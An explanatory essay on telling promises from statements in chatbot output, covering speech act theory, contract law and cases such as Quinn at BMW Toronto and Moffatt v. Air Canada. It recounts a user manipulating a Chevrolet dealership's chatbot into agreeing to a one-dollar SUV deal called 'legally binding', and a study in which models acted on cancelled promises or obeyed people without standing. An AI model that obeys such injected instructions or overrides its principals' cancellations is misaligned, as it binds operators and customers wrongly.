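# Detecting when a language model's output makes a binding commitment

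## What separates a commitment from a statement

Chatbots built on language models now answer questions for shops, banks, airlines and public offices. Most of their replies give information, but some amount to promises. Commitment detection is the task of identifying those replies.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot when a refund will come. The chatbot might write "refunds take five days". If they really take ten, the reply was wrong when the chatbot wrote it, and the shop can put it right by giving the correct figure, though it may also have to answer for what the customer did because of the wrong one. If the chatbot instead writes "I'll refund you on Friday" and no money arrives that day, a correction isn't enough, because the reply gave the customer a claim that only the refund, or the customer's agreement to drop the matter, can settle.

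Philosophers of language explain the difference through speech acts, which are what a speaker does in saying something, such as stating, asking, promising or ordering. The kind of act is the utterance's illocutionary force, which is distinct from its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat, though its words and content are the same each time. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, John Searle writes this structure as F(p), where F is the force and p is the content. A commitment detector has to identify F, whereas sorting chatbot replies by topic only separates them by p.

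### Austin's distinction and its collapse

The theory goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin's lectures, published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), in which he rejected earlier philosophers' assumption that to say something is always to state something true or false. He distinguished constative utterances, which report how things are, from performative utterances, which do the thing they name. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not describing one. The same goes for "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth" and for "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will. Austin held that performative utterances are neither true nor false but can fail in other ways, which he called infelicities. For instance, the person smashing the bottle may have no authority to name the ship.

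On this first version of the theory, "refunds take five days" would be a constative and "I'll refund you on Friday" would be closer to a performative. Austin himself later rejected this contrast. Even in the early lectures, he noticed that statements suffer from infelicities too. "The present King of France is bald", said when France has no king, seems void rather than false, like an attempt to bequeath something one does not own. Searle describes the collapse of the distinction as the main theme of Austin's book: making a statement is as much an act as making a promise or a bet.

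Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform with a single utterance. The locutionary act is uttering meaningful words, the illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, and the perlocutionary act is bringing about an effect by uttering them. When a shop clerk writes "I'll refund you on Friday", the locutionary act is writing that sentence with its meaning, the illocutionary act is promising, and the perlocutionary act may be calming the customer and keeping them from disputing the charge with the bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a rough way to tell illocutionary acts from perlocutionary ones. A speaker can urge someone to shut the door by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door", but can't persuade anyone by saying "I hereby persuade you".

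According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), this three-way division now has something like canonical status. Philosophers also still use the doctrine of infelicities and the term "performative" for utterances like "I promise" or "I hereby resign", but they no longer sort utterances into sayings and doings. Both refund replies are therefore acts, and the task is to tell a promise from an assertion. The customer's reaction is a poor guide, because people plan around "refunds take five days" just as they plan around "I'll refund you on Friday". Reliance is a perlocutionary effect, so it does not show which act took place.

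The meaning of a sentence is strong evidence of its force, but the setting can override it. L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1964 that the notion of force is superfluous. In his view, "I promise to read that novel" already means that the speaker promises, and when "I will read that novel" serves as a promise, the promise is implicit in its meaning. If Cohen were right, a detector would need only the meaning of the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the counterexample of a person who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in their sleep. The sentence keeps its meaning, but nobody has promised anything. Austin makes a similar point about words that an actor speaks on stage or a poet puts into a poem. Likewise, a chatbot asked to write a short story about a shop clerk can produce "I'll refund you on Friday" without giving any customer a claim to money.

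### Searle's five classes

Austin also tentatively proposed five classes of speech act. Searle found them unsystematic, partly because Austin had listed English verbs and treated each as marking a separate kind of act. But Searle kept Austin's definition of one class, commissives, as acts whose whole point is to commit the speaker to a course of action. He removed only some verbs that did not belong, such as "intend", since intending is not itself a speech act, although expressing an intention is. A person who says "I intend to refund you" expresses an intention, but the verb alone does not make the utterance a promise.

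Searle's own classification rests mainly on the point of the act, the mental state it expresses, and its direction of fit, which is whether the words are supposed to match the world or the world is supposed to match the words. He explains direction of fit with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops in a supermarket from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. But if both lists say "bacon" and the man actually picked up pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word. The shopper can't correct his by editing his list, because his purchases were supposed to match it.

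| Class | What the speaker does | Direction of fit | State expressed | Example in a chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Vouches for the truth of the content | Words to world | Belief | "Refunds take five days." |
| Directive | Tries to get the hearer to do something | World to words | Wish | "Please upload your receipt." |
| Commissive | Takes on a future action | World to words | Intention | "I'll refund you on Friday." |
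| Expressive | Expresses an attitude to something already taken as true | None | Varies: regret, gratitude, pleasure | "Sorry about the delay." |
| Declaration | Changes a status by saying so | Both at once | None | "Your claim is approved." |

(Searle called assertives "representatives" in the original paper.) Directives and commissives share a direction of fit, and Searle tried to merge them. He considered treating promises as requests to oneself, and requests as acts that place the hearer under an obligation, but could make neither analysis work. The two classes still differ in who has to act. That difference matters a great deal for a commitment detector, even though the wording may change by little more than a pronoun, as in "you'll need to send the form by Friday" and "I'll send the form by Friday".

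Declarations are also close to commitments. "I resign" and "you're fired" make what they describe true, if the speaker holds the right position in an institution such as a company, a church or a court. Searle adds a mixed type for officials who establish facts. An umpire who calls a player out makes a factual claim, which may be mistaken or even a lie, and also settles the matter for the game. "Your claim is approved" can work in the same way. It is a declaration if it comes from a system with the power to approve claims, but an assertive if the system only passes on an adjuster's decision. It is not a promise to pay in either case, although the approval may well create a duty to pay.

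### What a promise requires

Some years before the taxonomy, in *What is a Speech Act?*, Searle (1965) looked for conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a sincere promise free of defects, promising being one kind of commissive. Some apply to almost any speech act: the parties share a language, are conscious of what they are doing, and are neither joking nor acting under duress. Four other kinds of condition are specific to promising. They are easiest to follow when a human clerk writes "I'll refund you on Friday", which leaves aside whether a language model can meet them.

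The propositional content conditions require speakers to say that they themselves will do something in the future. The clerk's sentence meets these conditions. "I refunded you on Monday" doesn't, because nobody can promise to have done something. Nor does "your bank will refund you", because nobody can promise another party's act, though the clerk could promise to make sure the bank pays. Refraining counts as an act here, so "I won't charge you again" qualifies.

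Two preparatory conditions concern the circumstances. The first is that the hearer must prefer that the speaker do the act, and the speaker must believe so. This separates promises from threats. In Searle's example, a teacher tells a lazy student "I promise you I will give you a failing grade" if the paper comes in late. The words "I promise" add emphasis to a warning. Similarly, "I'll charge you a late fee on Friday" is not a promise to the customer, who doesn't want to be charged. The second condition is that it must not be obvious to both parties that the speaker will do the act anyway. If the refund was plainly going out on Friday whatever the clerk wrote, the promise has no point, and the customer may wonder whether something was wrong.

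The sincerity condition is that the clerk intends to make the refund. The essential condition is that the clerk intends the utterance to create an obligation to make it. Searle thinks the essential condition distinguishes promises and similar acts, such as vows, from other speech acts.

Searle limited his analysis to fully explicit promises and set aside hints and elliptical phrasing. Strictly, this excludes "I'll refund you on Friday", which doesn't contain "I promise", but extending the analysis to cover it is a small step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* uses a similar sentence, "I'll feed the cat", as an ordinary example of a speaker both expressing an intention and making a commitment.

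### Void promises and defective ones

Austin divides infelicities, the ways a speech act can fail to meet its conditions, into misfires and abuses. In a misfire, the act is not performed because no accepted procedure exists, the person or circumstances are wrong for it, or the participants carry it out incorrectly or incompletely. For example, a man who is already married does not marry again by going through another wedding ceremony. In an abuse, the act is performed, but the speaker lacks the thoughts or intentions that the procedure calls for, or fails to act on them afterwards. Insincere promises and broken promises are both abuses.

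A clerk who writes "I'll refund you on Friday" with no intention of doing so has still made a promise. Austin defends this view against the idea that promising is an inward act that the words merely report. The classic expression of that idea is in Euripides' *Hippolytus*, where the hero protests that his tongue swore but his heart did not. Austin remarks that this sounds high-minded but gives an excuse to bigamists and to gamblers who will not pay. He holds instead that "our word is our bond". Searle agrees that insincere promises are still promises, and amends the sincerity condition so that the speaker must take responsibility for intending to do the act but need not actually intend it. That is why "I promise to do it but I do not intend to" sounds absurd.

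Ogleznev (2019), in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, argues instead that there is no promise without the intention to act, because Searle's amended condition no longer distinguishes sincere promises from insincere ones. He is right that it doesn't, but this is a weak objection because the amendment was meant to cover both. His view also has the awkward implication that a customer deceived by the clerk could complain of deceit but not of a broken promise. Ogleznev also cites a case from the linguist Inge Egner, who studied promising among the Koma of rural Ghana. There a guest may say "I will come to the ceremony" to show regard for the host, when both know that the guest will not come and neither feels bound by the words. Ogleznev reads this as evidence against the sincerity condition. It bears at least as much on the essential condition, because the guest and host have no shared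 understanding that the words create an obligation. A detector developed on one community's habits of speech may therefore misclassify statements from another.

*The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman, 2022) uses mental states to explain why words can bind a speaker who never meant them. On this account, to promise is to express that one has resolved to act, and a resolution commits a person to acting, other things being equal. Someone who publicly expresses such a state takes on its commitments, even if they are not actually in that state.

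If the essential condition fails, however, there is no promise. Searle's example is Dickens's Mr Pickwick, who did not promise to marry the woman who thought he had, because he never meant to place himself under that obligation. The jury in the novel still finds against him. An utterance that fails the propositional content condition is also not a promise, but an assertion or some other act.

The preparatory conditions are harder to place because Searle's paper seems to give two answers about whether a promise stands when they fail. It describes a promise of something the hearer does not want as defective, which suggests that the promise stands. But its closing rules state that an utterance counts as undertaking an obligation only if the preparatory rules hold, which suggests that it does not. The sensible course is to separate two cases. If the hearer's aversion turns the utterance into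 a threat, as with the failing grade, there was never a promise. If the clerk misjudges what the customer wants and offers a refund instead of a replacement, the customer can decline, but if the customer does not object, the clerk still has to pay on Friday.

A promise can also fail for lack of uptake. Austin notes that someone must normally have heard it and understood it as a promise; otherwise one may doubt whether it was more than an attempt. If a filter blocks a chatbot's reply before the customer sees it, the chatbot has promised the customer nothing, though the reply may reveal a good deal about the chatbot.

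### Commitment to act and commitment to truth

The word "commitment" applies to assertives as well as commissives. Searle describes assertives as committing the speaker to the truth of what they say, and other theorists, including the philosopher Robert Brandom and the semanticists Bart Geurts and Manfred Krifka, make commitment the core of assertion too. *Commitments, beliefs and expectations in conversation* (van der Leer, 2026) surveys this work. On these accounts, a person who asserts something is obliged to act consistently with its truth, defend it when challenged, and answer for it if it proves false.

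On the rival view, to assert something is to express a belief and the intention that the hearer share it. Van der Leer collects cases that this definition handles badly. In one, a market trader in Marrakech tells a tourist "This souvenir costs 100 dirham", and both know that it is an opening bid. Neither believes the figure or expects the other to, yet the trader seems to have asserted it. Krifka observes that "the buffet is open" is stronger than "I believe that the buffet is open", which is odd if asserting is only expressing a belief. If asserting means vouching that something is true, the difference makes sense, because it is easier to defend a claim that you believe something than a claim that it is true.

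Geurts treats every commitment as a relation between two parties and a proposition, and so still has to distinguish promises from assertions. In a critical reply, *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, Harris (2019) explains that one party in this relation must act consistently with the truth of the proposition, and the other may rely on it and hold the first responsible if it is false. Both refund replies fit that description. For Geurts, the difference is that a promise creates a "telic" commitment, which sets a goal, whereas an assertion creates an "atelic" one. In van der Leer's example, a promise to be home by noon lasts until noon, while commitment to the truth of an assertion persists indefinitely. Even someone who says "it will rain tomorrow" remains answerable for that claim after tomorrow has passed.

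A deadline ends some commitments but not others. A promise to be home by noon ends at noon because nobody can keep it afterwards. If a shop promises a refund by Friday and hasn't paid it by Saturday, the refund is late, but the shop still owes it.

Harris also objects that a proposition about one's own future conduct is not enough for a promise. A person who tells an addiction counsellor "I am going to use drugs again. How can I stop myself?" is predicting relapse and asking for help. Geurts needs the notion of a goal to exclude such cases but insists that goals need not be psychological, and Harris finds that notion too obscure for the purpose. On Harris's account, a speaker who promises makes an intention public, and obligations arise because other people then build their plans on it. The objection is a good one and also applies to chatbot output. "I'll probably get some of these dates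 wrong" is in the first person and the future tense but promises nothing. The two theories mostly agree on which utterances by human speakers create obligations, but they disagree about speakers that may have no intentions.

The commitment view of assertion can still hold if the two kinds of commitment have different names. "Commitment" can mean an undertaking that makes someone answerable for a future action, and "commitment to truth" can mean answerability for a statement. A hearer can fairly respond to "refunds take five days" with "How do you know?", but that would be an odd response to "I'll refund you on Friday", where the natural question is whether the money has gone out. A speaker can also withdraw a claim alone, but needs the hearer's permission to take back a promise.

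Statements are hardest to distinguish from commitments when the speaker controls the facts. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* interprets commitment to the truth of a statement as an obligation to ensure that it is true. A weather forecaster can meet that obligation only by choosing words carefully. A shop that states "refunds take five days" can also meet it by paying within five days, and a customer still waiting on the tenth day may reasonably feel let down as well as misinformed. But the sentence describes a general practice rather than an act for this customer, so it is better labeled an assertion.

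### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Whether people and programs can draw these lines consistently has to be tested, and four measures recur in the evidence. Suppose 20 out of 100 chatbot replies contain a commitment. The base rate, the share of all replies that contain one, is 20 per cent. Suppose a detector then flags 30 replies, and 15 of those contain commitments. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that contain commitments, is 15 out of 30, or 50 per cent. Its recall, the share of replies with commitments that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 80 of the 100 replies correctly but have a recall of zero, so accuracy alone is not very informative when commitments are rare.

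Kappa (κ) measures agreement between labellers, corrected for chance. Suppose two people label the same 100 replies, each marks 20 as commitments, and they give the same label to 84. If each had marked 20 replies at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, with both choosing "commitment" for about 4 and "no commitment" for about 64. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance, which here is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

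## Deciding who is bound, and in what sense

Measuring a detector's precision and recall requires a list of real cases, so its builders must first decide what counts as one. For commitments, that depends on what "binding" means. When a shop's chatbot writes "I'll refund you on Friday", the words may be morally binding, so that the customer could fairly blame someone if no money came. They may be legally binding, so that a court would hold the shop liable for not paying. They may also be operationally binding, so that a program or member of staff now has a task to finish by Friday. A reply can be binding in one of these senses but not the others.

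### Three senses of "binding"

Promissory obligations differ from most moral duties in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises. People owe them only to those they have made promises to, unlike the duty not to harm others, which they owe to everyone. People also take them on voluntarily, by choosing to promise. A detector that looks for commitments in the moral sense should therefore flag "I'll check on your order again this afternoon", even though few customers would consider suing over a failure to do so.

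Courts in common-law countries such as England, the United States and most of Canada ordinarily enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. If a shop's chatbot writes "I'll add $50 to your account to apologise for the delay", the customer has given nothing for the credit. The shop breaks its word if it withholds the credit, but it may well have a defence in court unless the customer relied on the promise in a way that the law protects.

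The operational sense comes from research on software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. As *Empty Commitments* (2026) recounts, researchers first treated commitment as an agent's persistence in its own intentions, and later as a social relation between agents. Wei, Shen and colleagues build on the later idea in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026). They write a commitment as c = ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, where agent A owes creditor y the action α once condition φ holds. If a chatbot writes "Once your parcel reaches our warehouse, I'll refund you", then A is the chatbot, y is the customer, φ is the parcel's arrival and α is the refund. A system that stores all four items can act when the parcel arrives.

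The system also has to detect when a commitment has ended. Wei and colleagues use "standing" for the power to release an agent from a promise. The creditor has standing, as does anyone the creditor names or the operator's policy authorises. They tested six models in a simulated workplace chat where the agent had promised one team member something, such as booking a room once an agenda was final, and someone later cancelled. When the operator had no stated policy, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83 per cent of runs after a colleague without standing told it to. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open model, tended towards the opposite error, carrying out the promise in 69 per cent of runs after the creditor had cancelled it. It often acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later. A detector that outputs only "commitment" or "no commitment" would prevent neither error, because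 it doesn't record whom the agent owes or whether the promise is still in force.

An operator's policy can end a commitment in the operational sense without ending it in the moral sense. For example, a shop could adopt a policy that lets its managers cancel promised refunds. The software would then be right to drop a refund task when a manager cancels it, but the customer, who never agreed to the policy, would still have a complaint and perhaps a legal claim.

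### Can a language model promise?

Someone is bound in the moral sense only if they can be blamed for breaking the commitment, and the chatbot is the obvious candidate because it wrote "I'll". On Searle's account, though, a promise requires a speaker who intends to take on an obligation, and many philosophers deny that language models mean anything by their output. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) discusses this "attitudes objection" as it applies to assertion. Ants whose tracks happen to spell out a true sentence about the capital of Chad have asserted nothing, because they did not intend to produce speech. The objection concerns the ability to form intentions, not sincerity. A clerk who lies about a refund does not intend to pay but could form that intention, whereas critics doubt that a model can form any. A customer can sensibly ask whether a clerk who gave a wrong date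 made a mistake or lied, but these critics think a chatbot that gave one can only have malfunctioned.

*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. It argues that models cannot learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other people's mental states requires a causal theory, and that speech acts depend on that understanding. The claim about causation looks weakest, since models now routinely find out why a program fails by changing it and observing the result. The last claim is also doubtful because, as Williams and Bayne point out, toddlers start speaking long before they can reason reliably about other minds.

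Another objection is that models can't be held answerable for what they say. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and must be open to sanctions from those it deals with. They accept that models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but hold that these models fail the second. As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, sanctions work only if hearers keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and training on human feedback may make chatbots sensitive to this, but nothing is bad for a system that has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn compare such a system to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report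 errors, since pressing the button doesn't punish the thermometer.

Their argument is about assertion, but the requirement seems even harder to meet for promises, because the customer must be able to find the promisor later. A customer who returns on Saturday to complain may reach a new session with no trace of the earlier chat. The same underlying model may also be writing replies for the shop's competitors, and blaming it would not get the customer a refund.

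Williams and Bayne give three reasons to think that chatbots come close to asserting. First, informing people is arguably part of their function. Second, they switch between apparently different acts, such as warning, asking and telling stories, and people worry about false output in only some of these. Third, they defend, explain and retract what they have written, much as human speakers do. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have some of the features of an asserter or have them only partly. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day.

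The case is weaker for promising than for asserting. Williams and Bayne note that a chatbot able to assert might still be unable to perform other speech acts, and the evidence they cite for belief-like states is stronger than their evidence for intentions. In one experiment, researchers found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting activity along those directions, they made the models treat false statements as true. For intentions, Williams and Bayne cite work on "function vectors", internal states that trigger a task such as translating a text or naming a country's capital. A state that triggers a translation now is very different from an intention to pay someone on Friday. Classifying the chatbot as a "proto-promisor" would not settle much for the customer either, because whether the shop owes the refund is a yes-or-no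 question.

### Speaking for the operator

Many philosophers avoid these difficulties by holding that a chatbot speaks for someone else. In an example from Philip Nickel, which Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She does the talking, but the father makes the request and is responsible for it. On this view, when a shop's chatbot writes "I'll refund you on Friday", the shop makes the promise.

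Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear principal, meaning a person or organisation whose speech act it performs. That is a fair point about a general assistant used at home, but the principal of a shop's support bot is plainly the shop, which put the bot on its website to deal with its customers.

Their other objection, taken from Butlin and Viebahn, is that chatbots fit neither of the two kinds of proxy. A proxy who reads from a script only passes on the principal's words, and a modern chatbot does more than that. A proxy who can negotiate makes its own claims about what the principal wants, so it needs the same abilities as any other speaker, which on this view chatbots lack. A support bot that haggles over a price is closer to the negotiator. But the objection affects only whether the bot is answerable alongside the shop. A shop that lets a salesperson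 negotiate has to honour the resulting deals, whether or not the salesperson is also to blame for a bad one.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that operators cannot be held responsible for everything their systems say. He imagines a home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning after it is sold. The device "promises" to order a new product when the product comes out, but doesn't. Amazon cannot see why, finds no fault in the program, and says that the device is still learning. Löhr concludes that nobody is responsible for the broken promise, largely because Amazon lacks control over particular outputs. This inference seems too quick, since employers cannot control every sentence their clerks write either, yet they still have to keep the promises clerks make in the course of their work.

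Löhr also accepts the proxy view for ordinary purchases. If Alexa takes an order for chocolate and socks arrive, Amazon owes the apology. The same view fits most promises from a support bot, because they concern money, goods or appointments that the operator controls. His argument is stronger for a reply such as "I promise to be more careful in the future", because a shop would struggle to tell whether its chatbot had kept that promise, and a customer could hardly expect compensation if it hadn't.

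A detector for support bots can therefore treat "I'll" as "the shop will" without first deciding whether models have intentions. This also helps with a problem Cousens raises about email in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*. Someone who receives a promise or a job offer can no longer be as confident that a person wrote it. If the message comes from a company that uses a language model to write on its behalf, the recipient can hold the company to it whether or not a person wrote it.

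### The objective test

Courts can decide whether a model's words formed a contract without knowing what goes on inside the model, because they usually interpret human speakers' words and conduct objectively, as a reasonable person in the hearer's position would have understood them. The classic English statement of this test is in *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a dispute about a sale of oats. A person is bound, whatever they privately intend, if they behave so that a reasonable person would believe they were agreeing to the other side's terms, and the other side contracts on that belief.

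Two American cases show how far the test reaches. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed a note on the back of a restaurant bill agreeing to sell his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been drinking and was joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a television advertisement appeared to offer a Harrier fighter jet for seven million Pepsi points, and a viewer tried to claim one. The court held that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously.

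Lawyers also distinguish several kinds of statement that can look alike in a chat. These are examples that a car dealership's chatbot might write to someone selling a car:

| Kind of statement | Usual legal effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | The other side can form a contract by accepting | "We'll buy your car for $20,000. Reply YES to accept." |
| Invitation to deal | None, because it only asks others to make offers | "We're buying used SUVs this month. Bring yours in." |
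| Counter-offer | Rejects the earlier offer and makes a new one | "We can't pay $22,000, but we'll pay $20,000." |
| Acceptance | Forms a contract on the terms offered | "Agreed, $20,000." |
| Sales talk | None, if no reasonable person would rely on it | "Nobody in town treats sellers better." |
| Prediction | No promise, but possible liability for carelessness | "You should get about $20,000 for it." |

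The wording does not always make the category clear. In *Harvey v Facey* (1893), would-be buyers telegraphed to ask whether the owner would sell a property and what the lowest price was. The owner replied with only the price. The buyers "accepted", but the court held that the owner had only answered the question about price and had not made an offer. A chatbot that replies to "What's your best price?" with a number may likewise be answering a question without making an offer.

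In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), by contrast, the court made the company pay a £100 reward it had advertised for anyone who used its remedy and still caught influenza. The company argued that the advertisement was sales talk, but it had also announced that it had deposited £1,000 in the bank to show its sincerity.

In *Hawkins v. McGee*, a 1929 New Hampshire case, the court had to distinguish a promise from a prediction. Before operating on a boy's scarred hand, a surgeon told the family that the boy would be in hospital for three or four days and guaranteed a "hundred per cent perfect hand". The court treated the remark about the hospital stay as a prediction, but held that a jury could find the guarantee to be a promise, partly because the surgeon had pressed the family to let him operate. Both remarks were about the future, so future tense was not enough to tell them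 apart.

### When no employee read the message

Legislation on electronic commerce mostly prevents an operator from arguing that it agreed to nothing because nobody on its staff saw what the chatbot wrote. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Section 14 lets an "electronic agent" form a contract with an individual or another electronic agent. The Act's definition of the term covers programs that initiate actions or respond to messages without an individual's review. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but in their official comment they anticipated software that learns and acts autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

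Section 14 removes one obstacle to a contract, but a judge would still have to decide whether the chatbot's words were an offer, a prediction or something else. The Act's special rule on mistakes protects individuals who make an error when dealing with another party's electronic agent, so an operator whose own chatbot names the wrong price has to rely on the general law of mistake.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. A model law is a template with no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, this one attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Both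 conditions must hold, so a business cannot avoid being bound merely by showing that its chatbot did something unforeseeable.

### The BMW Toronto offer

A dispute between Zack Giacomelli and the BMW Toronto dealership reached the news in June 2026. Because his 2021 BMW X3, which was at the dealership, needed expensive repairs, he asked whether the dealership would buy it back. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that he then received texts from "Quinn from BMW Toronto". Quinn was a chatbot but, according to Carscoops, never identified itself as one.

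Quinn offered 27,162.79 Canadian dollars, the amount that Giacomelli still owed on the car. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* quotes the terms as "no money owing, and no cash back". This looks like an offer because it identifies the buyer and the car, gives a price to the cent, and explains what will happen to the loan. According to a reader's comment under the article, a screenshot shows Quinn telling Giacomelli that it would have "the team" review the car for a value. If so, he had more reason to believe that someone with authority had approved the figure.

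The figure was a mistake. Edelstein (2026) reports in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* that, according to the dealership's sales manager, the chatbot had confused the amount Giacomelli owed with the amount the dealership would pay, after a miscommunication by an employee. Courts generally do not let people take advantage of an offer that they know, or plainly ought to know, is mistaken. The dealership valued the car at no more than $20,000, so Quinn had offered about 36 per cent too much. That is a large error, but probably not one that a private seller would be expected to notice. The offer exactly matched the loan, which might have seemed odd, but could also have looked like an ordinary proposal to take the car and clear the debt.

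Giacomelli asked for $28,000 instead of accepting the dealership's offer of $27,162.79. In *Hyde v Wrench*, an English case of 1840, a seller offered a farm for £1,000 and the buyer replied with £950. When the seller refused, the buyer tried to accept the original price, but the court held that his counter-offer had ended the original offer. By the same reasoning, Giacomelli could no longer accept the dealership's offer unless it was renewed. Merely asking whether better terms are available does not end an offer, but news reports describe Giacomelli's message as a counter-offer.

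Quinn answered that $28,000 "sounds reasonable" and suggested that he come in to "lock in today at 3:30". Moments later, a salesperson called to withdraw the offer. The dealership was free to do so unless Quinn's reply had already accepted the $28,000 and formed a contract.

"Sounds reasonable" is weak evidence of acceptance on its own, because it is a comment on the price and people often say it to keep a negotiation going. The appointment makes the evidence stronger, because a seller could naturally understand that the price was settled and only the paperwork remained. According to Edelstein, a lawyer whom CBC News consulted similarly thought it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place. But "lock in" can equally suggest that nothing was settled yet, so the question is close. No court ruled on it.

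UCDA's *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, a column from an association of Ontario car dealers, argues that there was no enforceable contract, mainly because Giacomelli rejected the offer by making a counter-offer and the salesperson then withdrew the offer before any acceptance. This argument is correct but incomplete, because the column does not mention Quinn's reply to the counter-offer, which is the best evidence for a contract.

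The column also says that Quinn was not registered with OMVIC, the regulator of Ontario's car dealers, as a human salesperson must be, and that existing law doesn't provide for a chatbot to make contracts for a dealership. The claim about existing law seems wrong, because Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, passed in 2000, allows an electronic agent and an individual to form a contract by interacting. UCDA has a better point when it adds that Ontario law requires a written and signed contract for such a deal. If it does, Giacomelli could have lost in court no matter how clearly Quinn had agreed.

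The dealership reinstated the offer of $27,162.79 after CBC News contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted immediately. This was the price to which he had the weakest legal claim, because if Quinn had agreed to anything, it was $28,000, and otherwise the dealership owed him nothing. This exchange, which came after humans had taken over, was the only clear offer and acceptance in the episode.

### The Air Canada and Chevrolet cases

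News coverage of the BMW dispute often cited *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but that case was about a false statement rather than a promise. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked on the airline's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to a page linked in the same message, they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied within a week, but did not get the reduction.

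In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss, but not a promise. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, when it was simply part of the airline's website. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

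The remedy makes the case easy to mistake for one about a broken promise. Damages for a false statement put the claimant in the position they would have been in without it, whereas damages for a broken contract normally give them the value of what the other side promised. Here the two amounts were much the same. The Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt the CA$650.88 difference between the price paid and the cost of two bereavement fares, plus interest and fees. In effect, Air Canada had to give the discount that its chatbot had described.

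*Moffatt* therefore supports holding a dealership responsible for what its chatbot writes, but it does not show that Quinn's messages formed a contract. It is also weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada: A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot*, regards it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

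It has nevertheless remained the usual reference point. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, October 2026) said that no reported South African case had yet tested the question and that courts there might well follow the Canadian reasoning. *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia defamation case about a false accusation produced by ChatGPT, also concerned a statement. The court considered how a reasonable reader would understand the chatbot's output and ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the output had seen warnings about errors and had reason not to take it as fact.

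The best-known chatbot "promise" probably also supports the weakest legal claim. In December 2023, Chris Bakke instructed the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer wrote and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a 2024 Tahoe, a large SUV, for at most one dollar. The chatbot agreed to the deal and called it a legally binding offer. The dealership did not sell him the car.

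Bakke would very likely have lost under the objective test. A reasonable person in his position would have known that the dealership was not offering to sell a new SUV for a dollar, especially after dictating the words himself. The UNCITRAL rule on surprises would lead to the same result, because the dealership could not have expected the reply and Bakke must have known that. In Giacomelli's case, the dealership may not have expected Quinn's offer either, but he had little reason to suspect this.

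### What a detector can settle from the text

A detector that used only the chatbots' replies would rank these cases badly. The Chevrolet reply contains the most explicit words of commitment but probably had no legal effect, while "Sounds reasonable" may have formed a contract for $28,000 without any such words. The Air Canada reply reads as information about a procedure, yet it is the only one of the three that led to an order to pay. An operator worried about legal exposure therefore needs to check separately whether its chatbot's statements are true.

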